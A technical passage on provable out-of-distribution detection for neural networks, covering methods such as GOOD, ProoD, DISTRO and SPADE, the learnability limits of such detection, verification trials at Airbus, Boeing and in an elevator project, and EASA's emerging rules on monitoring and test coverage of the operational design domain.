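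| Training images | OOD images | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photos | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Digits | Clothes | 98.7% | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Digits | Letters | 98.7% | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, proof for all OOD training images | CIFAR-100 photos | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, proof for the easiest 80% | CIFAR-100 photos | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |

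The house-number result is excellent, but a guaranteed AUC below 50% is weak because random guessing has an AUC of 50% under any attack. For letters, the guaranteed AUC is 3.3% and the best attack lowered the AUC to 53.8%, so the true worst case is between those two values.

The web pictures included some from the CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence on all of them also lowered the network's confidence on familiar photos, which explains the poor ordinary AUC of 70.0%. Requiring a proof for only the easiest 80% of the OOD pictures fixed much of this problem but weakened the guarantee.

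GOOD reaches 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as its network reaches with ordinary training, so the method doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. But interval bounds become very loose in deep networks, so the team had to use a fairly shallow one, and a standard deeper network reaches 95%. When Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tried GOOD on CIFAR-100 in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

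### A separate discriminator

The 2021 method, ProoD, avoids this cost by leaving the classifier free to be any network. A small second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q that an input is in-distribution. With K classes, the final probability of class y is

p(y) = q · p₀(y) + (1 − q)/K

where p₀(y) is the classifier's own probability. Since p₀(y) can't exceed 1, the final confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K. If a proof shows that q is at most 0.2 throughout a box, then with ten classes the confidence there is at most 0.2 + 0.08 = 28%, whatever the classifier does.

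Only the discriminator needs training with interval bounds. If g is its output, then q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and training minimises

(average of log(1 + e^(−g(x))) over familiar images x) + (average of log(1 + e^(ḡ(z))) over OOD images z)

where ḡ(z) is the proved upper limit on g in the box around z. This takes one limit per OOD image, while GOOD needs one for every pair of classes.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, the same as with ordinary training. Its AUC was 98.3% and its guaranteed AUC 53.3% with house numbers as the OOD images, but these fell to 91.5% and 19.7% with CIFAR-100 images. The method also worked on larger pictures. For a network that recognises nine types of animal, the AUC was 99.8% and the guaranteed AUC 67.4% with aircraft photos as the OOD images.

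Attacks by Meinke and colleagues lowered the AUC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value on every OOD collection, so the guarantees were nearly tight. A stronger verifier could raise them only slightly, and larger gains would need a better discriminator.

ProoD also fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks on inputs far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the activations it receives are never negative. Along a straight line away from the data, these activations normally grow without limit, so g falls towards minus infinity and q towards zero. The final confidence then approaches 1/K, an even split across the K classes. The proof requires at least one of these activations to keep growing, which was true in every case the team checked.

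Both methods limit misses only in boxes around images already identified as OOD. The guaranteed scores carried over to OOD collections not used in training, which is encouraging, but they may not carry over to collections that weren't tested. An operator also has to choose a threshold, and Meinke and colleagues concede that no method of the time gave a useful limit on how many altered OOD images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

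### Later certificates

Since 2021, researchers have extended such guarantees to more networks and more kinds of change, but the evidence that the guarantees themselves are stronger is thin. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many copies of an image with random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class has an average probability p above ½, then

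confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) for every change of length less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here, length is straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, the confidence is at most 80% for changes shorter than 0.03. At p = 0.7 the limit is 112%, which rules nothing out because confidence can't exceed 100%.

This works for any network, but the limit applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. In practice the limit is also only probable, because the team estimates p from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Their full system, DISTRO, combines ProoD's classifier and discriminator with a model that removes noise from images.

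On CIFAR-10, Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUC of 89.0% for straight-line distance, compared with 52.4% for ProoD. This guarantee is much weaker than it looks, partly because the measure counts certificates of any length above zero. The measure also gives a score of 0, the most suspicious possible, to every image with p of ½ or less, although the method gives no limit on the confidence near such images. As a result, an OOD image without a certificate counts as caught. For boxes, where the measure doesn't have this problem, the guaranteed AUC was 59.5%, compared with 59.6% for ProoD.

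DISTRO resisted actual attacks better, with an AUC of 83.2% compared with 64.2%. Retraining all the methods on the same type of network shrank the gap to 71.7% against 64.6%. Some of the gap may come from the random noise in the system, which makes standard attacks less effective.

Smoothing can also certify detectors of faulty products. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a certified AUC of 98.2% on photos of grids, for changes of length up to 0.2. Changing a single colour value by 0.2 would reach that limit, and the method can't add much more noise because the noise would hide the defects. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* introduces a verifier for changes such as rotation and different lighting, which are much more likely to affect a camera in service than an attacker's pixel changes.

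### Modelling the extremes of the training data

SPADE, from the French defence company Thales and the University of Paris-Saclay, needs no OOD images to set up. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, start from the distance between an input's activations and those of similar training examples:

1. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and rescale each list of activations to length 1.
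2. For each example, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
3. In each class, keep only the distances above a high threshold t, and fit a curve to them.
4. In service, measure the new input's distance to its k-th nearest training example in the predicted class. Decline to answer if the fitted curve makes so large a distance improbable.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate how high a rare flood will be from records of ordinary ones. For a wide range of distributions, the amount z by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows

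P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/s)^(−1/ξ), or exp(−z/s) when ξ = 0

so step 3 has to estimate only the shape ξ and the scale s. Suppose 10% of the distances in a class exceed t = 0.30, with ξ = 0 and s = 0.05. The chance that one of these exceeds 0.45 is e⁻³, or 5%. A cut-off at 0.45 would then reject about 0.5% of the familiar inputs in that class.

Atienza and colleagues write that SPADE rejects inputs from outside the training distribution with probability 1 − τ, where τ is a small number the engineer picks. But the curve describes only the training data, so it limits only false alarms. An unfamiliar input still passes if its activations land close to a training example. The claim holds only if "outside the distribution" is defined as having an extreme distance, which is the criterion SPADE already uses to reject inputs.

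They also prove a limit for adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker alters a training example of class A so that the network predicts class B. Let D be a distance that nearly all pairs of examples from A and B exceed, and d the cut-off for class B. To pass the check, the altered input's activations must end up within d of an example of B, so they have to move by at least D − d. If the activations can change at most K times as fast as the input (K is a Lipschitz constant), then with probability at least 1 − τ, SPADE either declines to answer or

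size of the attacker's change ≥ (D − d)/K

For a whole network, K can be so large that the guarantee is worthless, so the team also proves a version with a local K that is valid near one training example. On CIFAR-10, the local values of K for a standard network were about 14 to 16, which gave a minimum change of about 0.0017. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the smallest possible change to a stored image is one step in one value, or 0.0039, so the guarantee rules out only changes that no stored image can contain. With the same D − d, K would have to fall below about 6.5 before the guarantee ruled out even a single step.

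On ImageNet, SPADE detected OOD images about as well as the plain nearest-neighbour distance it is built on. The table gives AUCs:

| OOD images | SPADE | Nearest-neighbour distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 61.9% | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| NINCO (near) | 78.0% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 85.3% | 84.6% | 87.8% |
| Textures (far) | 95.9% | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.2% |

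The fitted curve does make SPADE less dependent on the amount of stored data. When the team kept only a small fraction of the CIFAR-100 training data, SPADE's results barely changed, while the plain distance got clearly worse at detecting near-OOD images. Storing and searching fewer examples would help on a small computer.

Another theorem covers attackers who alter OOD images. It guarantees that SPADE still detects the altered images if the change is small enough, but it requires a second fitted curve, for how close OOD inputs come to the training data. Engineers can fit that curve only to the OOD images they have, so the guarantee about missed detections covers only inputs that behave like those images.

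### Guarantees from samples

Engineers can test a detector on random samples and calculate what the results imply, rather than proving something about every point in a region. *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2022) does this for detectors in systems such as self-driving cars. The detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and to reconstruct the image from that code. It then checks whether an image's code falls within limits derived from familiar data.

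The detector is verified by drawing codes at random from the distribution the autoencoder has learned and counting how often they violate the limits. This gives a PAC guarantee, like those for a network's average error, that the detector's error rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. The method was then checked on images from CARLA, a driving simulator.

If none of the samples is an error, the calculation is the same as for a clean test record. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% takes 688 error-free samples, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about 6.9 million. These numbers are manageable because drawing codes takes little compute. But ε is again only an average, so if the autoencoder never learned to represent snow, the error rate in snow could be 100%.

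Many recent detectors use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by ranking the scores of a calibration set, made up of familiar inputs not used in training. The street-scene monitor for PolyYolo set its threshold in a similar way, using 100 images. A detector that flags only scores in the top 5% then has a false-alarm rate of 5% for any network, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so any one set may give a somewhat higher or lower rate.

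Some papers describe a limit on false alarms as a guarantee of detection. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, study agents that learn by trial and error. Their detector predicts the environment's next state and warns when the prediction is far off. They say it guarantees a true positive rate, but they set the threshold using only data from the training environment, which can determine only the false-alarm rate. By contrast, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* says that guaranteeing detection is impossible without either assumptions about the OOD cases or recorded failures. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that when the familiar data is modelled poorly, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the detector misses more OOD inputs.

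A detector can keep such a guarantee while it misses nearly everything. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes an attack that moves the features of each OOD input part of the way towards the nearest familiar example:

| Distance moved | False alarms | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

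An operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

Recorded failures make it possible to limit how often a detector misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets the threshold of a robot's failure detector so that, with high probability, the false alarm rate stays below one chosen level and the rate of early failure detection stays above another. Operators want both guarantees, but they apply only to failures from the same source as the recorded ones.

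### What no detector can learn

A better algorithm could not remove the need for assumptions about OOD inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several theorems showing when no algorithm can learn the task, along with conditions under which one can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows which assumptions are enough.

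In their setting, an algorithm receives samples of familiar inputs and no OOD inputs. If a share α of the inputs in service is OOD, its error is

(1 − α) · (false-alarm rate) + α · (miss rate)

The task is learnable if some algorithm can, with high probability, bring this error arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions that engineers consider possible.

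If the two distributions overlap, some errors are unavoidable, as with the reading of 30 that could be Celsius or Fahrenheit. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the task isn't always learnable even when the distributions don't overlap. For example, suppose the familiar inputs are a million different numbers, equally likely, and the OOD input is a single number that is not among them. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains at most 0.1% of the familiar numbers. If the detector accepts numbers outside the sample, it always misses the OOD one, and if it rejects them, it gives a false alarm on at least 99.9% of familiar inputs. More samples would help if there were known to be a million familiar numbers, but there could be a billion.

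They show that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, just one percentage point below the error of a detector that accepts everything.

The picture improves a lot with a known gap. If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar input, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. This is the same construction as a neighbourhood around each training point, with a radius that has a justification. The results for this and other assumptions are:

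| Assumption | Learnable? | Can engineers know in advance how much data is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | – |
| A known gap τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, with two or more inputs | – |
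| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

The set of familiar inputs is convex if every point on the straight line between any two of them is also familiar. Convexity is a reasonable assumption for some ranges of speed and altitude but not for photos, since the average of two dog photos is not a normal photo of a dog.

Even a learnable detection problem can require an impractical amount of data. Suppose each input has ten features ranging from 0 to 1, and the gap is 0.1, measured as the largest change in any feature. Each box around a training example is 0.2 wide, so covering the whole space takes at least 5¹⁰ examples, almost ten million. Fewer are enough if real inputs fill only part of the space.

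Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have helpful properties, such as a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. But a gap between inputs does not guarantee a gap between their activations. The two-input network from earlier sections gives the distant point (−3, −3.2) the same activations as a training point, so a monitor that uses only those activations cannot tell the two points apart.

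A guarantee about misses therefore has to specify which OOD inputs it covers. For example, engineers can guarantee that the system flags every input more than 10 knots from all training examples by measuring those distances. In the aircraft whose two airspeed sensors always agreed in training, this check would catch the iced-up sensor, because a pair of readings of 100 and 0 is at least 50 knots from any pair that agrees. It would still miss the failure if both sensors iced up together and read 80 knots.

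## Trials in aviation and other industries, and what regulators ask for

In trials, Airbus, Boeing and a European elevator project used neighbourhood proofs to audit real or prototype networks before deployment. None of them used a proof to flag unfamiliar inputs in service. European aviation guidance calls for evidence both that a network is stable near known points and that the system detects when its inputs no longer match the conditions engineers designed it for.

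### Proofs on industrial networks

The Airbus figures in this table come from Ducoffe and colleagues. The Boeing figures come from *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021), and the elevator figures come from *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina). The neighbourhood is the largest change allowed to each input.

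| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Neighbourhood | Tool | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, structural stresses | 216 | 330 | 5% | Attacks, CROWN, exact solver | 552 of 1,000 points | 320 s in total |
| Boeing, image classifier | 195,075 | About 100,000 | 0.0001 | Venus | 20 of 20 images | 42 min per proof |
| | | | 0.001 | | 6 of 20 images | 45 min per proof |
| | | | 0.01 | | 0 of 20 images | – |
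| Boeing, landing, no collision ahead | 8 | 256 | 0.05 to 1.5 | Venus | 50 of 50 points | Under 1 s each |
| Boeing, landing, collision ahead | 8 | 256 | 0.5 | Venus | 48 of 50 points | Under 1 s each |
| | | | 1.5 | | 45 of 50 points | Under 1 s each |
| Elevator, type of fault | 187 | 48 to 192 | 0.001 | pyNeVer | 3 of 3 networks | 8–13 s each |
| | | | 0.01 | | 2 of 3 networks | 8–13 s each |
| | | | 0.1 | | 0 of 3 networks | 9–25 s each |
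| Elevator, size of fault | 187 | 48 to 192 | 0.001 to 0.1 | pyNeVer | 0 of 3 networks | 12–27 s each |

Airbus wants its network for maintenance. Maintenance programmes often assume that every aircraft in a fleet has had similarly heavy use, so many parts are serviced too early. Simulations can estimate the stresses on an individual aircraft from its recorded loads, but they are too slow for routine use, so the network approximates their results more quickly.

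More training did not make the network more stable. Attacks found counterexamples near 442 of the 1,000 test points after two passes through the training data, and near 448 after 500 passes. The longer training also made proofs harder. The fast verifier left 4 points undecided after two passes and 23 after 500, and the exact solver needed about 13 seconds for each of those 23.

Some of these failures may not be errors. Suppose a stress is the difference between loads of 100 and 80, so its correct value is 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the correct stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29. The Airbus requirement allows a stress of this size to change by only 5%, to between 19 and 21, so a perfect network would fail. Ducoffe and colleagues found that violations mostly involve stresses above 10, where this 5% rule applies instead of a fixed margin of 1. They plan to train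 for stability and look into looser limits. Used as a run-time check, the current requirement would reject about 45% of ordinary inputs.

Boeing's image classifier is the only one of these networks that also flags unfamiliar inputs. Boeing trained it on pictures of ground vehicles and people, and held back pictures of aircraft to use as novel objects. The classifier reports a novel object when its confidence in each known class is below that class's threshold. With the thresholds Boeing used, the false-alarm rate was 20% and the overall error rate was 30%, which is far too high for most aviation uses.

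The proofs covered only whether small changes to a picture could alter this verdict. In one case, changing each colour value by at most 0.01 changed the verdict from vehicle to novel object, which would cause a false alarm. A change from novel object to person would cause a miss.

The proofs for this classifier cover almost nothing in practice. If colour values run from 0 to 1, neighbourhoods of 0.0001 and 0.001 are smaller than a single colour step, so they contain no other stored image. At 0.01, Venus proved nothing, found counterexamples for ten of the 20 images and timed out on the other ten after two hours each. Today's verifiers would probably do better, judging by the VGG-16 results in VNN-COMP.

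The landing network was much easier to verify. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of an aircraft and another vehicle to predict whether they will collide, and the system abandons the landing if the probability exceeds 75%. Boeing trained it in a simple simulator. The trial used 100 points that the network already classified correctly, so the results don't measure its accuracy.

Kouvaros and colleagues also varied one input at a time by up to 1. Changing the other vehicle's speed could cancel the collision warning near three of 50 points, compared with one point for each of the other seven inputs. They point out that a slower vehicle might really avoid the collision, in which case the network should change its answer. Engineers would have to run each counterexample through the simulator to tell such cases from errors.

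The elevator networks were trained on 2,517 simulated journeys. Siemens simulated three faults: an ageing pulley, a damaged bearing and a sliding problem. One set of networks identifies the fault, and another estimates how far the elevator's behaviour is from normal. Guidotti and colleagues report one verdict for each network and neighbourhood size, not a share of points.

The second set had to meet a very strict requirement that the output change by at most 2ε when every feature changes by at most ε. A formula that added up three of the 187 features would fail, because its output could change by 3ε. Guidotti and colleagues say that pyNeVer found violations for all three networks, but they used its over-approximate algorithm, so some of these may be failed proofs rather than actual violations.

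None of the elevator networks can report an unknown fault. The classifier assigns one of its three faults to every journey, even when the elevator has a different fault, such as a worn cable. Proving that the classifier's answer is stable would not enable it to report an unknown fault.

### Attack first or prove first

In 2024, Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, recommended a procedure for companies that want to check a network. It comes from two French research organisations, IRT SystemX and CEA, and has three stages:

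1. Try to prove that the network is robust.
2. If the network is too complex or has too many inputs for a proof, attack it with methods that search for counterexamples.
3. If the attacks succeed, strengthen the network, for example by adding noisy copies of the training data.

This is a proposal, and the researchers leave industrial trials to future work. They also give a good reason to reverse the first two stages, which is that it is too early to spend time on proofs if simple attacks already defeat a network.

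The Airbus trial supports running attacks first. On the network with 500 training passes, the attacks took 11.5 seconds and found every point that the exact solver later confirmed as unstable. Without them, the fast verifier and the exact solver together took 827 seconds instead of 320, because the solver had to find the counterexamples itself. Running attacks first will save less time on more robust networks, where attacks seldom succeed.

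Khedher and colleagues list gradient masking among the defences. It hides the information that many attacks use to choose a direction, which can make counterexamples harder to find without removing them. After changing the network, a company should therefore attempt a proof again, because if it only repeated its attacks, it could wrongly conclude that the network had become stable.

### Where the European rules stand

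The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap for AI in 2020 with three phases: guidelines, rules based on them, and adaptation to later systems. The guidelines are in a concept paper that sets numbered objectives for companies. Companies should provide quantified guarantees about performance on new data (LM-04), evidence that the trained network is stable (LM-12), and evidence that it is robust in adverse conditions (LM-13). These three objectives are close to Cofer's distinction between generalization, stability and robustness.

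EASA began the second phase in November 2025, when it opened its first proposed AI rules for comment as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice is not binding. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, have also been drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on how to develop and certify aviation products that use machine learning.

The detailed methods are still unsettled. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, work from the concept paper and describe its means of compliance as "anticipated". One of these, for objective DM-08, calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with enough completeness and representativeness. They say nobody has yet determined how a company should show that coverage is complete enough.

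### What EASA's joint projects found

EASA has tested these ideas in projects with industry. In ForMuLA, which ended with a report in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. They used these methods and statistical techniques to assess data quality and check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The estimates help ground staff plan maintenance, so an error does not directly affect an aircraft's controls in flight.

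ForMuLA showed that formal methods can address several EASA objectives, but EASA concluded that the tools need further development for networks with many inputs. The VNN-COMP results for Collins's component-life networks are encouraging on this point.

The ForMuLA report also proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each one has enough examples. Stefani and colleagues point out that its demonstration used only two variables, the type of mission and the operating environment, and that the researchers judged coverage by looking at a plot. The report does not specify how small the subspaces should be.

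The next project, MLEAP, ran from May 2022 to May 2024. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the verification company Numalis carried it out for EASA, and EASA (2024) presented the results at a conference. The results represent the companies' views, not EASA policy.

One test used a classifier that detects craters in pictures from space, with an accuracy above 95%. The team tried to prove that its answer stays the same when every pixel can change slightly:

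| Change per pixel | Proved with zonotopes | Proved with polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,129 of 1,312 images | 1,212 of 1,312 images |
| 2 | 72 of 1,312 images | 157 of 1,312 images |

The team asked whether the sharp drop reflects a real weakness or the limits of the method. At the larger size, polytopes, which give tighter bounds here, proved 85 more images stable than zonotopes did, so loose bounds explain at least 85 of the zonotope failures. The other 1,155 images remain undecided. Attacks like those in the Airbus trial would probably settle many of them, and the team lists this as future work.

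Stability checks also helped find mistakes in training data. A heartbeat classifier was unusually unstable around some recordings, and the team traced this to a wrong label. They recommend measuring stability around every training point and having people inspect the outliers. This seems a practical use of neighbourhood analysis even when a full safety proof isn't feasible, because an inconclusive result only means that somebody spends time checking a label.

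The team tried many generalization bounds for performance on new data. The bounds were too loose for deep networks, though some were tight for small networks with a lot of data. Simple tests were often more informative. An Airbus speech recogniser for air-traffic control did very well on recordings from a few French airports but poorly on those from other European airports. A network for finding damage on aircraft scored 41% on lightning strikes, far below the target of 95%. It had only 28 training pictures of lightning strikes, and adding more would help it more than any proof about its current weights.

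### Monitoring in service

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from EASA and the Swiss flight-control software company Daedalean, treats OOD detection as essential. Its main example is a camera system that looks for other aircraft. Guarantees from test data hold only if the test data and the inputs in service come from the same distribution, so engineers have to check both.

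They describe three kinds of check. A system can monitor explicit conditions such as altitude, speed and time of day. It can measure the brightness, contrast and entropy of the whole image or parts of it. Or it can use a learned detector, such as an autoencoder.

The first two reduce an image to a few numbers, which makes them simple to explain but less sensitive. If the numbers have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but the images can have the wrong distribution even when the numbers don't. For example, two collections of runway pictures can have the same brightness and contrast although only one contains snow.

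Correcting an image can also hide a problem. Software can brighten a very dark picture until its average brightness is normal, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. A monitor that measures brightness after the correction would miss the problem, so engineers should measure brightness before correcting the image.

Cima and colleagues rate how serious it would be if the system for detecting other aircraft failed completely:

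| Failure | System that advises a pilot | Fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| With a warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| No warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| No warning, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

In these ratings, a correct warning reduces a failure from hazardous to minor when a pilot is on board, because the pilot knows to look outside. Without a pilot, the failure is still rated hazardous even with a warning, because the aircraft has lost its means of seeing the threat.

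Regulators ask companies to quantify the probability that the monitor misses OOD data. Suppose one image in 10,000 is OOD and the monitor misses 10% of those. One image in 100,000 then gets through without a warning or a performance guarantee, which at 30 images a second is about one every 56 minutes. Engineers can estimate the miss rate for fog or darkness if they have pictures of those conditions. No test can measure how often conditions that nobody has thought of will occur, or how often the monitor will miss them.

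A monitor also cannot make up for a poor network. Cima and colleagues criticise the arrangement in an American standard, ASTM F3269-17, where a trusted monitor supervises an untrusted system and switches to a simple backup when something goes wrong. EASA does not accept the standard as a means of compliance. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, without making them less frequent. Some tasks also have no simple backup. For example, a taxiing aircraft can stop, but stopping on a runway is dangerous.

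Cima and colleagues discuss a taxiing system that did check for unfamiliar images in operation. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors show it too far from the centreline, if a conventional vision program's result differs from the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety. Cima and colleagues, by contrast, want the combination of the network, the software that tracks aircraft from image to image, and the OOD monitor in their own system to meet a high assurance level. This is more demanding, but it makes sense if the guarantee for the network depends on the monitor.

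### Proving that tests cover the ODD

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a way to show that tests cover the whole ODD:

1. Combine related variables where this hides no safety-relevant difference, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out how the remaining variables depend on each other.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and keep any doubtful ones.
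4. Divide each variable into intervals, with smaller intervals where safety is more sensitive.
5. Check that every remaining cell contains at least one test, and add tests where one is missing.

Coverage is the number of cells with a test divided by the number of cells that need one, and it has to reach 100%.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its variables include the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, and the time until their closest approach. Physics rules out many combinations. If each aircraft moves vertically towards the other at 3,200 feet per minute, the highest speed in the operational design domain, they close about 530 feet in five seconds. So an aircraft 1,500 feet above is no threat if the closest approach is five seconds away. The method removed about 60% of the cells while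 keeping all the safety-relevant ones, and listed those that had no test.

The choice of intervals matters more than this reduction. With 100 intervals for height difference, 32 for each vertical speed and 60 for time, the grid has 6.1 million cells, before counting the system's previous advice. The team had 1.97 million data points, which could cover at most 32% of them. A grid with a single interval for the other aircraft's vertical speed has only 192,000 cells. It is much easier to cover, but a test with that aircraft climbing can then also count for one with it descending, which may need different advice. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that each interval is small enough, as well as the percentage of cells covered.

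### Deriving the ODD from data

The coverage method needs a list of variables and limits, which experts usually write. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded data instead. They place a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each recorded point and combine the kernels into one affinity score. With a single variable, the formulas are

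αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²)

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

where xᵢ is a recorded point and wᵢ is the width of its kernel, which depends on how far away the neighbouring points are. An input is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

Suppose the recorded points are 0 and 2, both widths are 1 and the threshold is 0.5. At x = 1, each kernel gives 0.61, so the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85 and the input is inside. At x = 4, the affinity is 0.14, so the input is outside.

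If engineers know that a particular point is OOD, an algorithm shrinks whichever kernel contributes most to the point's affinity and repeats this until the affinity is low enough. If x = 1 is OOD and its affinity must be at most 0.3, halving the square of the width at each step takes four steps. Both widths are then 0.5 and the affinity is 0.25. The ODD now has a gap between the two recorded points, which a convex region drawn around the data could not have.

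This method is a smoother version of drawing a neighbourhood around each training point, and it can serve as a run-time monitor. The researchers set the threshold with held-out data, which limits how often the monitor wrongly rejects familiar inputs. The only guarantee against missed OOD inputs is that the OOD points engineers supplied fall outside the accepted region.

An ODD derived from the training data is weak evidence that those data are complete, because the data cover it almost by construction. If nearly all recorded take-offs are from airfields near sea level, the method may place a 14,000-foot airfield outside the ODD, even if the aircraft has to operate there. Comparing the derived ODD with one written by experts would be more useful, since every difference points to missing data or to a condition the experts forgot.

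### Whether coverage is enough

Coverage rules partly address the objection to representative data. A random sample can easily miss a situation that arises once in 100,000 inputs, but a coverage rule requires at least one test of that situation if it has its own cell. For TaxiNet, a grid over time of day and cloud cover would have required pictures from clear early afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused trouble.

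A test at one point in a cell doesn't settle what the network does in the rest of it. Stefani and colleagues concede that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. In VerticalCAS, one test can represent a cell spanning 30 feet in height, one second in time and 200 feet per minute in vertical speed. The spike of 31 neurons described earlier would fit inside such a cell without reaching the test point.

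A proof for each cell would close this gap, as in the hybrid version of ACAS Xu. The fast verifier in that study would take about ten minutes to check 192,000 cells, and slower verifiers would need additional time for the cells it left undecided. Engineers would still need to know the correct advice throughout each cell. Such proofs are realistic for small networks that reproduce a table, and a regulator could reasonably ask for them.

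Full coverage also makes a test set less representative, so its error rate no longer estimates the error rate in service. Suppose a network fails on 0.01% of inputs in a cell that accounts for 99.9% of use, and on 50% of inputs in a cell that accounts for the other 0.1%. With equal numbers of tests in each cell, it fails about 25% of them. In service, its failure rate is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%

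The MLEAP team found the same tension between completeness and representativeness. Engineers can handle it by reporting results for each cell and weighting them by how often each cell occurs, but the weighting requires a separate, representative record of real use.

Coverage is also limited to the variables on the list. Cima and colleagues show a detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mount. A grid over altitude, speed, weather and time of day could be full without including any pictures of traffic cones.
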